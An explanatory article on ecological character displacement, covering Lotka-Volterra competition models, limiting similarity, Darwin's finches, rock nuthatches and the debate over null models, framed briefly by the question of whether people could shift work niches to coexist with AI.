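# Character displacement and niche shifts: how competing species come to coexist, and whether humans could do the same beside AI

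## Competition, niches and the conditions for coexistence

Character displacement is the evolution of differences between species that harm each other because they are alike, usually by competing for food. When two similar bird species need the same seeds, for example, individuals whose beaks suit other seeds raise more young, and over generations the two species come to eat different things. Biologists have studied the process mainly because it might explain how closely related species coexist. The same reasoning bears on the newer question of whether people could keep making a living beside AI systems that do the same work, by moving to tasks and resources for which AI does not compete. Both questions depend on the conditions under which competitors can coexist at all.

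### Niches and places

A population's niche is the range of resources it uses and conditions it lives in, including what it eats, where it feeds and nests, and the temperatures it lives at. For people beside AI, the niche is the tasks others pay them to do and the physical resources they live on. A niche shift is any change in diet, habitat or activity, whether it evolved or individuals learned or developed it within their lifetimes.

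Two species with overlapping niches compete only if a resource they share is scarce. *Interspecific Competition*, a teaching text from NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology, defines a limiting resource as anything for which demand exceeds supply, such as food, space or nesting sites. Two bird species that eat the same seeds do each other little harm in a year when seeds are plentiful.

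Scarcity also limits a species that lives alone, and the population size it then reaches is called its carrying capacity, or K. The Russian biologist Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), measured one by putting five individuals of *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled organism that feeds on bacteria, into a tube with half a cubic centimetre of nutrient medium. Daily counts showed the population growing fast, then levelling off at about 375 towards the fourth day. When the tube was nearly empty, each cell could add about 2.3 new cells a day. By day four, growth per cell had fallen to less than 2% of that rate. Gause pictured the tube as holding 375 places, with growth slowing as the places filled.

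Individuals of a rival species also take up places, though not necessarily one each. The competition coefficient, α, measures how much one individual of a rival species reduces a population's growth, compared with one more member of the population's own species. If α is 2, each rival has the same effect as two extra members of the home species, and if α is ½, each has half the effect of one extra member. Gause expected α to be zero for species in separate niches and close to one for species that use the same niche in much the same way. It can be well above one if each rival eats a great deal or fouls the water.

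### The two-species model

The standard model of competition carries the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. It gives each species a growth equation of the kind that fitted Gause's tube, and adds the places that the rival occupies:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂]

N₁ and N₂ are the population sizes of the two species at a given moment, and r is the rate at which a population grows when nothing limits it. α₁₂ is the effect of one individual of species 2 on species 1, and α₂₁ is the effect in the other direction. The term in square brackets is the share of a species' places that is still vacant.

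Coexistence is stable if each species can increase again after becoming rare. To find out when that happens, suppose that species 2 has dwindled to a handful while species 1 stands at its full carrying capacity. Species 1 then occupies α₂₁K₁ of the places that species 2 could use. Species 2 has K₂ places in all, so it can grow back only if α₂₁K₁ is less than K₂. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives a condition for species 1, and stable coexistence requires both:

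α₂₁ < K₂/K₁ and α₁₂ < K₁/K₂

For two species to coexist, the coefficient that measures the rival's effect on each species must be smaller than that species' carrying capacity divided by the rival's. Growth rates are not part of this condition. If only one species meets its condition, that species takes over. If neither does, the species with a sufficient head start wins.

Competitive exclusion is the disappearance of one species because a rival uses the same limiting resource better, and it follows from these conditions. If both species live on a single food, and an individual of species 2 eats twice as much as an individual of species 1, then α₁₂ is 2 and α₂₁ is ½. Species 1 can recover from rarity only if K₁ is more than twice K₂, and species 2 only if K₁ is less than twice K₂, so no pair of carrying capacities allows both to recover. Gause's cultures fit this result. Macmillan's *Competitive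 Exclusion or Coexistence?* describes how *P. caudatum* died out in tubes with *P. aurelia*, which also fed mainly on floating bacteria, but persisted with *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast.

The American biologist Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized the idea as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". If two populations that do not interbreed occupy the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually replace the other. Hardin illustrated this with an imaginary savings bank that has two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to what each holds. The depositor with the better rate eventually has everything, but this can take a long time. If the deposits start equal and interest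 is added yearly, one account would take some 70,000 years to grow to a thousand times the other.

Hardin also argued that no experiment could refute the principle by itself. If two similar species persist together, someone who accepts the principle concludes that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed, and looks again. Hardin defended this by comparing the principle to Newton's first law, which physicists also cannot test in isolation. Even if that comparison holds, the principle is a weak guide to any particular case, because the fact that two species live together is not evidence of how they do it.

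Field cases are messier than test-tube experiments. Red squirrels have declined in Britain as grey squirrels have spread, and the University of Sheffield's *Interacting populations 1* uses the pair as its example of exclusion, while noting that a squirrelpox virus plays a significant role in the replacement. The model leaves out disease, chance, migration and environmental change. It also treats K and α as constants, as NIMBioS points out. That simplification matters most here, because α changes as species evolve apart.

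### A worked example

Suppose two species have carrying capacities of 1000 and 800, and both coefficients are 0.9. Species 1 meets its condition because 0.9 is less than 1000/800, or 1.25, but species 2 fails to meet its own because 0.9 is more than 800/1000, or 0.8. A full population of species 1 takes up the equivalent of 900 places for species 2, which has only 800, so species 2 dies out.

Now let the two diverge until both coefficients are 0.7. Species 1 at full strength takes up 700 of the 800 places, and species 2 can grow into the remainder. Setting both growth rates to zero and solving gives the numbers at which the populations settle:

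N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁) = (1000 − 560)/0.51 ≈ 863

N₂ = (K₂ − α₂₁K₁)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁) = (800 − 700)/0.51 ≈ 196

Both species survive, but on very different terms. Species 1 has lost about 14% of the numbers it had when alone, and species 2 about three quarters. Further divergence helps, though slowly:

| Both coefficients | Species 1 | Species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1000 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1000 | 0 |
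| 0.7 | 863 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 875 | 625 |
| 0 | 1000 | 800 |

The two species can coexist once the competition coefficients fall just below 0.8. This is the pair's limiting similarity, the greatest niche overlap at which both can persist. Just below this limit, species 2, the weaker competitor, survives only in small numbers. It recovers half its original numbers only when the coefficients have fallen to 0.5, and all of them only when the niches no longer overlap.

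In the example, species 2 disappears at 0.9 even though both coefficients are below 1. Many textbooks state that competitors coexist if each inhibits itself more than it inhibits the other, which readers can easily take to mean that they coexist whenever both coefficients are below 1. *Lotka-Volterra formulation*, part of an open LibreTexts textbook, warns against the rule and attributes the confusion to the K terms, which obscure the strength of the interaction when carrying capacities differ. It uses the same test as this section, which is whether each species can increase from low numbers while the other is at its carrying capacity.

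The shortcut does work if harm is measured, as in *Direct competition and mutualism*, by the share of a population's maximum growth rate that one individual removes. In the example with coefficients of 0.9, one individual of species 1 removes 1/1000 of its own species' maximum growth rate and 0.9/800, or about 1/889, of its rival's. So species 1 inhibits species 2 more than it inhibits itself, which is why it wins.

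Besides becoming different, the weaker species can survive by getting better at living on the shared food. If the coefficients stay at 0.9 but species 2's carrying capacity rises from 800 to 950, its threshold rises to 0.95, and the two species settle at about 763 and 263. *Secondary Sympatry as a Sorting Process* (Anderson and Matute, 2025), a review of how related species come to share a range, uses the standard names for these two effects. A difference is stabilising if it weakens competition between species relative to competition within them, and equalising if it narrows the gap in competitive ability. The two can substitute for each other up to a point. With both coefficients at 0.9, the weaker species needs a carrying capacity above 90% of its rival's, but with both at 0.5 it needs only more than half.

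A niche shift can therefore fail if it leads a species to poorer resources. Suppose species 2 gets both coefficients down to 0.7 by turning to a food so scarce that its own carrying capacity falls to 650. It still dies out, because 0.7 is more than 0.65. Anderson and Matute raise a related difficulty for seed-eating birds that come to prefer different sizes of seed while living apart. The difference prevents competition only if the place where the birds later meet has enough seeds of roughly both sizes.

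### How competitors come to differ

Populations are sympatric when they live in the same place and allopatric when they live in separate places. The classic sign of character displacement is that two species differ more where they are sympatric than where they are allopatric. Biologists have used "character displacement" to mean both this pattern and the evolutionary process that might produce it. The process is now the more common meaning, and Anderson and Matute define it as adaptive divergence between sympatric species in response to the disadvantages of being similar.

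Besides competing for food, animals of different species may waste effort courting each other or produce hybrid young that do badly. Reproductive character displacement is divergence that avoids these problems. For example, the females of one frog species might evolve to respond to a narrower range of calls. *Character Displacement* (Pfennig and Pfennig, 2009) treats this and ecological character displacement, which is divergence over resources, as two responses to the same evolutionary problem. Only the ecological form concerns how a population makes its living, and "character displacement" on its own usually refers to that form.

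Even when species compete over resources, evolution in response to a rival is just one way for a difference to arise. An island might have two species of seed-eating bird, one with a thick beak that takes large seeds and one with a fine beak that takes small ones. They may have evolved apart after they met, because birds with intermediate beaks faced competition from both sides and raised fewer young, while the others passed on their more extreme beaks. This process, called character displacement, works through inheritance, so it takes generations and needs some birds with suitable beaks to begin with.

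The birds may instead have changed within their own lifetimes. Plasticity is a change in an individual's body or behaviour in response to its surroundings, without genetic change. A bird can switch to small seeds the same day it finds the large ones gone, and in some animals the young grow differently depending on what they eat. Such a change is a niche shift but not character displacement, and a change of diet, at least, can reverse just as quickly if the rival leaves.

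The remaining possibility is that neither species changed after they met. Each had evolved its beak somewhere else, for reasons unconnected with the other, and the two could settle on the same island only because they already differed. Anderson and Matute call this filter species sorting. More than one of these histories can apply to the same pair. Anderson and Matute imagine two species that evolved half their difference in separate places and half after they met. The species could never have come to live together without the first half, and Anderson and Matute count the case as sorting followed by displacement.

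All of these birds might look alike to a visitor to the island, and the equations give the same outcome for a given set of competition coefficients and carrying capacities, however those values arose. But a change of diet may take only an afternoon, while a new beak takes many generations, and a species already declining because of a competitor may not survive that long.

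## From Darwin to limiting similarity, 1859 to 1967

### Darwin's principle of divergence

The idea that competition makes related forms differ goes back to Charles Darwin (1859). In *The Origin of Species*, he introduced it with pigeon breeders. One fancier prefers birds with slightly longer beaks, and another shorter ones. Because fanciers admire extremes, both keep choosing birds further from the middle, and the two breeds grow less alike. Darwin imagined something similar with horses, where some breeders want speed and others strength. Both neglect the animals in between, which tend to disappear.

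Wild animals have no breeders to favour the extremes, so Darwin proposed that competition does this instead. Once a meat-eating mammal is as numerous as its country can support, it can increase further only if some of its descendants take places that other animals now hold, perhaps by hunting new prey, climbing trees, living in water or eating less meat. The more these descendants differ from one another, the more places they can fill. Darwin called these "places in the polity of nature", which is close to the modern idea of a niche.

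Competition also removes intermediate forms. Darwin expected it to be most severe between forms that most resemble each other in habits, constitution and structure, so improved descendants would usually exterminate their parent species. But both could survive if the descendants reached another country, or quickly adapted to a new way of life in which they did not compete with the parent form.

Rice and Pfennig (2007), in *Character displacement*, equate character displacement with what Darwin called divergence of character. The two match only loosely, because Darwin was mainly explaining how one species splits into many over thousands of generations, while character displacement usually concerns two existing species that meet.

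Some of Darwin's evidence fits species sorting at least as well as divergence. On a piece of turf three feet by four, Darwin counted 20 plant species from 18 genera and eight orders. This shows that close neighbours tend to be very different, but they may have been different when they arrived. Darwin also cited a list of 260 foreign plants, from 162 genera, that had established themselves in the northern United States. Of those genera, 100 had no native species there. Darwin inferred that native plants would have gained by diverging to a similar degree, but the foreign plants had evolved their differences elsewhere.

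### Lack and the finches of Daphne Major

The British ornithologist David Lack applied the argument to the Galápagos finches, which he studied there in 1938 and 1939. On large islands such as Santa Cruz, the small ground finch and the medium ground finch live together and have clearly different beaks. Daphne Major, a tiny island, had medium ground finches but no established population of the small species, and the islets of Los Hermanos had the reverse. In both places the beaks were intermediate in depth, so the two species looked much more alike where they lived apart than where they lived together.

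*The classical case of character release* (Boag and Grant, 1984) recounts how Lack changed his explanation of these birds. In 1945 he saw no evidence that the differences between islands were adaptive, and thought the intermediate birds probably came from crosses between the two species. Two years later, in his book *Darwin's Finches*, he reversed this view without having made a new expedition, after "appreciating the force of Gause's contention" that species with similar ecology cannot live in the same region.

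Lack now doubted that the intermediate birds were hybrids. As far as he knew, the two species lived side by side on many islands without interbreeding, so it would be odd for them to mix in just two places. The intermediate populations also included no birds as large as the largest medium ground finches elsewhere, or as small as the smallest small ground finches. Lack suggested that one species had died out on each island, or that the islands were too small to support both. The remaining species would then have had the foods of both to itself, and a beak of intermediate size would have suited it best. By this account, the medium ground finch of Daphne was unusually small because no smaller competitor was eating the small seeds.

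Schluter and Grant (1984), in *Determinants of Morphological Patterns in Communities of Darwin's Finches*, credit Lack's book with the influential conclusions that much of the variation among the finches is adaptive, particularly to diet, and that differences between species often result from competition for food. The Daphne case was weak evidence for the second, because Lack was comparing islands and had not observed the finches competing or a beak changing. Robert Bowman, who did the next major study of the finches, objected in 1961 that the islands also differ in their plants. Finches could have evolved different beaks to suit different seeds while living apart, then settled into separate niches when they met.

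Lack accepted much of this. By 1969 he attributed the differences between islands partly to vegetation and partly to the other finches present. Most textbooks kept repeating the 1947 version, as Boag and Grant complain. Their fieldwork on Daphne later pointed to a mixture of hybridisation, local food supply and freedom from competitors.

### A name for the pattern

The American entomologists Brown and Wilson (1956) introduced the term "character displacement" in a paper of that name, which gathered cases like Lack's from other animals. They described a pattern in which two closely related species differ clearly where their ranges overlap but may be hard to tell apart elsewhere. They pointed out that the same pattern can be read as divergence where the species meet or as convergence where they do not. The differences could be in body, behaviour, physiology or ecology, and Brown and Wilson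 assumed they were genetic.

Brown and Wilson conceded that the pattern they described might in some cases be a coincidence, but they thought it usually had a cause. In a passage that Anderson and Matute quote, Brown and Wilson suggested that it arises most often when two newly evolved species first meet after a period of isolation. The two then diverge further, either because they compete for resources or because they interfere with each other's breeding.

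Their leading example was two Asian birds, the western rock nuthatch (*Sitta neumayer*) and the eastern rock nuthatch (*Sitta tephronota*), whose ranges overlap in Iran. *A model for character displacement based on competition between species* traces the data to work Vaurie published in 1951. Carr (2005), in *Character displacement in Sitta nuthatches*, summarises beak measurements from a series of sites. Where each species lives alone, their beaks are about the same size. Where they live together, their beak measurements do not overlap. Birds with different beaks may avoid competing by eating seeds of different sizes, but beak measurements alone cannot show this. A re-examination in the 1970s also weakened the case.

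The name caught on quickly. In the Quanta Magazine article *Does Competition Drive Diversity of Species?*, the evolutionary biologist Jonathan Losos said that after the 1950s "just about everyone saw it everywhere", and that biologists attributed any difference between coexisting species to competition.

### From pattern to process

In 1972 Peter Grant, who would later lead the fieldwork on Daphne, proposed tidier terms. He used *character shift* for any change in one species associated with the presence or absence of another. He called the shift *character displacement* if the other species' presence caused it and *character release* if its absence did. Lack's finches were a case of release if the small-island birds came from larger islands where both species lived.

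Grant's scheme made sense of the finches, but it also changed the meaning of "character displacement". A biologist who wrote in 1960 that two nuthatches showed character displacement was reporting measurements, but after 1972 the same statement could be a claim about why their beaks differed. Nobody renamed the original pattern. Grant's term also covered species becoming more alike, whereas biologists now normally use it only for divergence. Anderson and Matute call the resulting vocabulary "a semantic state-of-anarchy". They have some sympathy for a proposal to restore Brown and Wilson's meaning, but fear that it would now only add to the confusion.

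The double meaning matters because a study can find the pattern without the process. Species sorting can produce the pattern if one species already varies from place to place and a rival settles only beside the populations that differ enough from it. Goldberg and Lande (2006), in *Ecological and Reproductive Character Displacement on an Environmental Gradient*, warn against restricting studies to the classic pattern, since species can also evolve in response to each other without producing it.

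### Hutchinson's ratio

In 1959 G. Evelyn Hutchinson, an ecologist at Yale, offered a figure for how different two species have to be, which Lack's finches and the nuthatches had not shown. He collected cases of birds and mammals that seemed to show character displacement, and compared the lengths of the birds' beaks and the mammals' skulls. Where two species lived together, the larger measurement was between 1.1 and 1.4 times the smaller, with a mean of 1.28. Hutchinson tentatively suggested that two species might need a ratio of roughly 1.3 to occupy separate niches at the same level of a food web. For animals of the same shape, a ratio of 1.3 in length means one weighs about 2.2 times as much as the other.

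The figure was easy to remember and to test with a ruler, but it did not establish the minimum difference that species need to coexist. Hutchinson had averaged the ratios of pairs that were already coexisting, including some with a ratio of only 1.1. He had also chosen cases in which displacement seemed to have occurred, so his list could not show how often species coexist with smaller differences, or how often similar ratios arise for other reasons.

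### The overlap of two bell curves

MacArthur and Levins (1967), in *The Limiting Similarity, Convergence, and Divergence of Coexisting Species*, instead used theory to look for a limit on how similar coexisting species can be. They started from the Lotka–Volterra equations and tied the competition coefficient to what each species eats.

Suppose that two birds differ only in the size of seed they take. Each has an optimum, the size it takes most often, and takes fewer seeds the further they are from that size. A graph of its diet is a bell curve whose standard deviation, w, measures how varied the diet is. About two thirds of what the bird eats lies within w of its optimum. Both species have the same w, and their optima are a distance d apart. With x for seed size, measured from the first bird's optimum, the curves are:

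u₁ = exp(−x²/2w²) and u₂ = exp(−(x − d)²/2w²)

Two individuals compete to the extent that they take the same seeds, which the product of their curves measures. The competition coefficient compares a rival with a member of the bird's own species. It is therefore the total of u₁ × u₂ over all seed sizes, divided by the total of u₁ × u₁. The first product can be rearranged as:

u₁u₂ = exp(−d²/4w²) × exp(−(x − d/2)²/w²)

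The last factor is a bell curve with the same height and width as u₁ × u₁, only centred halfway between the two optima. Its total is therefore the same and cancels in the division, leaving:

α = exp(−d²/4w²)

If the optima coincide, α is 1. Moving them half of w apart lowers α only to 0.94, because the curves still overlap almost entirely. At a separation of one w, α is exp(−0.25), or 0.78, and at two w it is exp(−1), or 0.37.

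The formula gives a distance for the worked example in the previous section, where carrying capacities of 1000 and 800 meant that both species survived only if α was below 0.8. Setting exp(−d²/4w²) equal to 0.8 gives d = 2w√(ln 1.25), or about 0.95w. If the standard deviation of each bird's diet is 1 millimetre, their favourite seeds have to differ by just under a millimetre. With the same carrying capacities, the two populations settle as follows:

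| Distance between optima | α | Species 1 | Species 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1000 | 0 |
| 0.5w | 0.94 | 1000 | 0 |
| w | 0.78 | 958 | 54 |
| 1.5w | 0.57 | 806 | 341 |
| 2w | 0.37 | 816 | 500 |
| 3w | 0.11 | 926 | 702 |

### A third species in the middle

MacArthur and Levins also considered a species that tries to live between two others. Suppose all three have the same carrying capacity K, and the newcomer's optimum is a distance d from each neighbour's, with a competition coefficient of α between them. The neighbours are then 2d apart, so the coefficient between them is α⁴, and each settles at K/(1 + α⁴). Together they take up 2αK/(1 + α⁴) of the newcomer's K places. The newcomer can increase from rarity only if this is less than K, which means 2α must be less than 1 + α⁴. This holds when α is below about 0.54, or d is more than about 1.56w. Two equally matched species without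 a third can coexist at any separation above zero.

The middle species might evolve, and MacArthur and Levins found a separate limit, L, that determines in which direction. If its two neighbours differ by more than L, it evolves towards a position between them, and if they differ by less, it converges on the nearer one. When the neighbours are far apart, competition is weakest midway between them. When they are close together, their bell curves add up to a single peak in the middle, and a species just to one side of that peak faces less competition if it moves further to that side, which brings it closer to one neighbour. If the neighbours are equally abundant and all seed sizes equally plentiful, L is about 2.8w. So competition can make a species more like one of its rivals, at least for a time.

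### Why the limit is not a universal number

The formula assumes that species differ in only one way, such as the size of seed they eat, and that their diets have the same shape and width. It also assumes that competition depends only on overlap and is equally strong in both directions. MacArthur's later derivation from the feeding process also required that no food ever run out completely, and later theorists showed that the results can change considerably if one does. Real species can differ in several ways at once. Two birds that take the same seeds may find them in different places, and MacArthur and Levins concluded that more species can coexist when niches have more dimensions. The table also keeps species 2's carrying capacity at 800 wherever it moves, although the new food might be scarcer.

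Even if every assumption holds, the required separation depends on how close the species' carrying capacities are. For two species it is 2w√(ln(K₁/K₂)), where K₁ is the larger carrying capacity and K₂ the smaller. If the larger is 1000, the required separation is 1.67w when the smaller is 500, 0.95w when it is 800 and 0.20w when it is 990. If the two are equal, any separation is enough.

*Limiting similarity revisited* (Szabó and Meszéna, 2006) describes how theorists pursued the point. In 1972 Robert May and MacArthur found no clear lower bound on similarity in the model itself, but a limit of about w reappeared when they let the environment fluctuate. In 1979 Jonathan Roughgarden showed that an unbroken continuum of species could coexist if carrying capacity followed a suitable bell curve along the resource line. Meanwhile, many ecologists came to think their colleagues had overrated competition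 relative to predation and disturbance. One of them, Michael Rosenzweig, described limiting similarity as "quicksand that trapped the energies of community ecologists for more than ten years".

Szabó and Meszéna tested limiting similarity in computer simulations. They started with 1001 competing species evenly spaced along a line and varied the curve of carrying capacity. With Roughgarden's bell curve, all 1001 survived. With a flat curve that ended abruptly at both sides, most died out and the survivors were about 2.6w apart. Irregular curves, which Szabó and Meszéna considered more natural, gave average gaps of roughly 2.7w to 3.7w. Roughgarden's result is therefore a special case, and earlier mathematical work had shown that an arbitrarily small change to the curve can destroy it. Szabó and Meszéna concluded that limiting similarity is a good rule of thumb but not an absolute limit. Very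 similar species can coexist only within a narrow range of conditions, and a small change that favours one can eliminate the other.

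## The dispute over chance and the six criteria, 1970 to 1992

According to the evolutionary biologist Dolph Schluter, most naturalists believed by the mid-twentieth century that competition drives related species apart. The idea began to lose favour in the 1970s. Its best-known example turned out to have a simpler explanation, and critics pointed out that hardly anyone had worked out how much coexisting species would differ if competition had no effect on them.

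### Grant and the nuthatches

Brown and Wilson's example was a pair of rock nuthatch species whose beaks are similar where each lives alone and different where both live together. Peter Grant studied the birds in southwestern Iran, where their ranges overlap, and published a re-examination in 1975. He found that beak size in each species changes gradually across its range, and that these gradients continue into the zone of overlap and account for much of the difference between the species there.

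For example, suppose a western species' beak gets 1 millimetre shorter with every 400 kilometres east, and an eastern species' beak gets 1 millimetre longer with every 400 kilometres west. At the far ends of their ranges, both have beaks 26 millimetres long. Where they meet, 1000 kilometres from either end, their beaks measure 23.5 and 28.5 millimetres. Someone who measured birds only at the two ends and in the middle would find Brown and Wilson's pattern, although neither species had responded to the other. A departure from the gradient, such as a jump in beak length at the edge of the overlap, would be better evidence of displacement. One criterion in Schluter and McPhail's (1992) *Ecological Character Displacement and Speciation in Sticklebacks* is that the differences where two species overlap should not be predictable from geographic variation elsewhere.

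Grant had weakened the evidence for displacement in the nuthatches without showing that it never happened. Gradients can also hide displacement. If conditions favour longer beaks further east, two species might differ more at opposite ends of the region than where they overlap, even if competition has pushed them apart there.

Elverici, Önder and Perktaş (2021) later found genetic evidence, reported in *Mitochondrial Differentiation and Biogeography of Rock Nuthatches*, that in both species the birds of Iran's Zagros Mountains have long been isolated from the rest. The Zagros birds are therefore separate lineages, and their differences from nuthatches elsewhere could have arisen for many reasons besides competition.

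### How a null model works

Hutchinson's ratio of 1.3 had a similar weakness, because he had not calculated what ratios would arise by chance. Ecologists began to calculate this with null models, which generate imaginary communities without regard to how similar the species are.

Suppose that an archipelago has six species of finch, with beaks 8, 9, 10, 12, 14 and 18 millimetres long. One island has the three species with beaks of 8, 14 and 18 millimetres. Perhaps competition kept more similar species from living there together. A null model tests this in four steps:

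1. List the species that could have reached the island. This is the species pool, which here contains all six.
2. Draw three species from the pool at random.
3. Divide each beak length by the next smaller one and note the smallest ratio. On the real island the ratios are 1.75 and 1.29, so the figure is 1.29.
4. Repeat the draw many times, and count how often the random communities have a smallest ratio at least as large as the real one.

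A computer usually draws the species at random, but six species can form only 20 trios, so we can check them all. Five have a smallest ratio of at least 1.29. The island matches Hutchinson's average of 1.28 almost exactly, but a random draw would produce a smallest ratio of 1.29 or more one time in four. Biologists usually reject chance as an explanation only when such a probability is below 5%.

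Competition could still have had an effect on the island despite this result. Even the most widely spaced trio possible, with beaks of 8, 12 and 18 millimetres, would turn up in one draw out of 20, so no set of three species there could bring the probability below 5%, however fiercely they competed. Combining islands can bring it lower. If four islands had acquired their species independently and each had a one-in-four result, the probability of getting all four by chance would be 1 in 256.

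Sinclair, Mosimann and Meeter (1985), in *Tests for character displacement*, found that statistical tests of this kind had low power at typical sample sizes, meaning they had a poor chance of detecting a real effect. They blamed the controversy largely on a lack of clearly stated hypotheses and tests.

### What the random communities showed

In 1979 Donald Strong, Lee Ann Szyska and Daniel Simberloff applied the method to birds. They compared species on islands off Mexico and California with random draws from the nearby mainland, and Galápagos finches with random draws from the archipelago. The species that lived together generally differed no more in size than those drawn at random. Strong and colleagues concluded that random processes could explain most of what Lack had attributed to competition among the finches. They also rejected Bowman's food-supply explanation.

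In the null model, "random" means only that a species' chance of living on an island did not depend on how closely it resembled the other species there. That chance may still have depended on other things, such as the island's plants or how far the finches had to fly to reach it.

In 1981, Simberloff and William Boecklen re-tested published claims based on Hutchinson's ratio, which held that coexisting species differ in size by some minimum or constant ratio. They found that chance could account for many of the reported patterns. They calculated the ratios expected if sizes fell at random on a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, rather than drawing real species from a pool. If the smallest of three species has a beak 10 millimetres long and the largest has one of 20, the middle species' beak must be between 13 and about 15.4 millimetres long to differ from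 both by a ratio of at least 1.3. A beak length placed at random between the other two on the logarithmic scale falls in that range about 24% of the time.

### Pools that competition had already shaped

Defenders of competition replied that the species pool was the wrong standard of comparison. Strong and colleagues had drawn their random communities from finches living in the Galápagos. If competition had already eliminated some species from the archipelago, or made the survivors diverge, its effects were present in the random communities too. In the extreme case where the same three well-separated species lived on every island, every random draw would reproduce the real community, and the test would find no sign of competition.

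Suppose the archipelago in the six-finch example once had two more species, with beaks of 15 and 17 millimetres, and competitors drove both to extinction. Adding them to the pool raises the number of possible trios to 56, of which seven are spaced at least as widely as the real island's. The probability of drawing such a trio at random falls from one in four to one in eight. A biologist who knew only the six survivors would underestimate how unusual the island was.

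In 1984 Robert Colwell and David Winkler named this problem the Narcissus effect, after the youth in Greek myth who gazed at his own reflection. They simulated competing species on a computer and showed that a null model could miss the competition.

The objection was sound, but the defenders had trouble using it because nobody could list the species that competition had removed. If biologists could add imaginary species to the pool, they could make almost any island look exceptional. The better answer was to find cases that stood out even against a reasonable pool. By 1992 Schluter and McPhail could cite evidence of non-random sizes in Darwin's finches, bird-eating hawks, the weasel family and the small cats of Israel.

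### The ghost of competition past

Even a convincing departure from chance would not show that species had evolved apart. Joseph Connell, an ecologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argued in *Diversity and the coevolution of competitors, or the ghost of competition past* (1980) that ecologists had accepted this idea without good evidence. He wanted proof that competitors had diverged, that competition was the cause, and that the divergence was genetic. Some fossil sequences met the first requirement, but no living competitors did. Connell knew of only one case in which anyone had run even part of the field experiments needed to meet the other two.

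Connell also gave a reason to expect such divergence to be rare. A parasite has to live where its host does, so each is constantly exposed to the other. Competitors do not need each other and may meet only now and then, especially where there are many species. Connell's evidence was a fungus that attacks wheat. Strains exposed to one resistant variety for long periods evolve the ability to infect it, but lose that ability when they move to a variety without the resistance. He had no comparable evidence for competitors, and assumed that a varied set of rivals would slow their evolution in the same way.

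The "ghost" in the title is past competition, which nobody can observe because it is supposed to have ended. Suppose two bird species eat different seeds, and removing one has no effect on the other. A believer in displacement can say that they competed until they diverged. If the birds eat the same seeds, the believer can say that they must divide up something else, such as where they feed. Connell called this second explanation "a convenient loophole". Comparing diets therefore cannot refute the hypothesis, because a believer can explain either result.

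Morris (1999), in *Has the ghost of competition passed?*, notes that theories of habitat selection allow competitors to coexist stably in separate habitats with no competition between them. An absence of competition today could therefore result from successful displacement in the past, but it could also mean that the two species never competed.

Connell proposed a way to tell these apart using animals or plants that had never met the rival. Researchers would move some of them to a place where the rival lives and remove the rival from part of it. If the newcomers use a narrower range of food or habitat beside the rival than without it, competition can restrict the species. To test whether the long-term residents have evolved, researchers would compare them with the newcomers on the plots without the rival. If the residents' niche is still narrower there, and stays narrower when they are moved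 to places that never had the rival, Connell would conclude that the difference is genetic.

That conclusion may be too quick, since adult animals can keep habits or body shapes they developed when young. Raising the offspring of both groups in the same conditions would be a stronger test. But Connell's design makes the hypothesis refutable. If newcomers use the same range with and without the rival, something other than competition from that rival narrows the residents' niche.

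### Finch beaks and the food on each island

In 1985, Schluter, Trevor Price and Grant returned to Lack's finches to address Bowman's objection that the islands differ in their plants. They compared populations of small and medium ground finches on islands that have both species to populations on islands that have only one of them, controlling for differences in food supply.

They could do this because earlier fieldwork had measured the seeds on each island. Finches with deeper beaks can crack larger and harder seeds, so they could estimate from the available seeds how many birds of any given beak depth an island could feed. This estimate has one or more peaks when plotted against beak depth, and a species living alone should evolve towards one of them. If the peaks lie at different beak depths on two islands, the finches' beaks should differ even if neither island has a competitor.

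Schluter and McPhail later acknowledged that the number of finch species on an island and their average beak sizes partly reflect the number and position of peaks in its food supply. But Schluter, Price and Grant still found strong evidence of displacement after allowing for this. The two species differed more where they lived together than food supply could explain.

Their study answered Bowman's objection better than any comparison of beaks alone could. It still used seeds counted in the twentieth century to explain beaks that had evolved earlier, and it relied on natural differences between islands rather than an experiment. Schluter and McPhail thought the best way to control for food would be to add or remove species experimentally.

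### The six criteria

In their 1992 paper on sticklebacks, small fish that live in some Canadian lakes, Schluter and McPhail combined the objections into six criteria. They drew on earlier proposals by Grant and others. Each criterion is meant to exclude a different explanation for why two species differ more where they live together.

| Criterion | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| 1. Chance is not a plausible cause of the pattern | Chance |
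| 2. Differences between populations with and without the rival have a genetic basis | Plasticity |
| 3. The greater differences result from evolutionary change, and not just from the failure of similar species to coexist | Species sorting |
| 4. Differences in the body reflect differences in resource use | Unrelated function |
| 5. Places with and without the rival have similar food, climate and other relevant conditions | Differing environments |
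| 6. Independent evidence shows that similar individuals compete for food | No actual competition |

Null models address the first criterion. To test the second, researchers can raise young from different populations on the same food. If the young still grow up with different bodies, diet during growth cannot fully explain the differences.

The fourth criterion is necessary because a beak or a jaw can differ for reasons unrelated to food. The nuthatches failed it for decades, although they had been the exemplary case since 1956. Mohammadi, Kaboli and colleagues (2016) point out in *Trophic niche partitioning between two Rock Nuthatches* that no one had shown that the two species divide up their food. They examined the gut contents of birds from a contact zone in Iran and found that the larger eastern species ate larger bugs and beetles, and larger, harder seeds. The two diets overlapped considerably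 overall, but the insects that each species ate most overlapped little in size. This links body size to food, as the fourth criterion requires, but it does not show that competition caused the difference.

The fifth criterion covers both Grant's objection about gradients and the possibility that one place lacks a resource. An island without small seeds will not support a fine-beaked finch, whether or not competitors live there. Schluter and McPhail added that unequal resources do not rule out displacement, but make its full effect uncertain.

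According to Nakano (2020), support for Brown and Wilson's theory has risen and fallen, and researchers responded to the explicit criteria with more rigorous studies. The third and sixth criteria are particularly hard to meet.

### Species sorting

The idea of species sorting is older than both Lack's book on the finches and the term "character displacement". Anderson and Matute trace it to Bernhard Rensch's 1933 German treatise on speciation. The biologist Ernst Mayr later used the idea to explain why related species in certain lakes occupied separate niches. He thought they had acquired their differences before they met.

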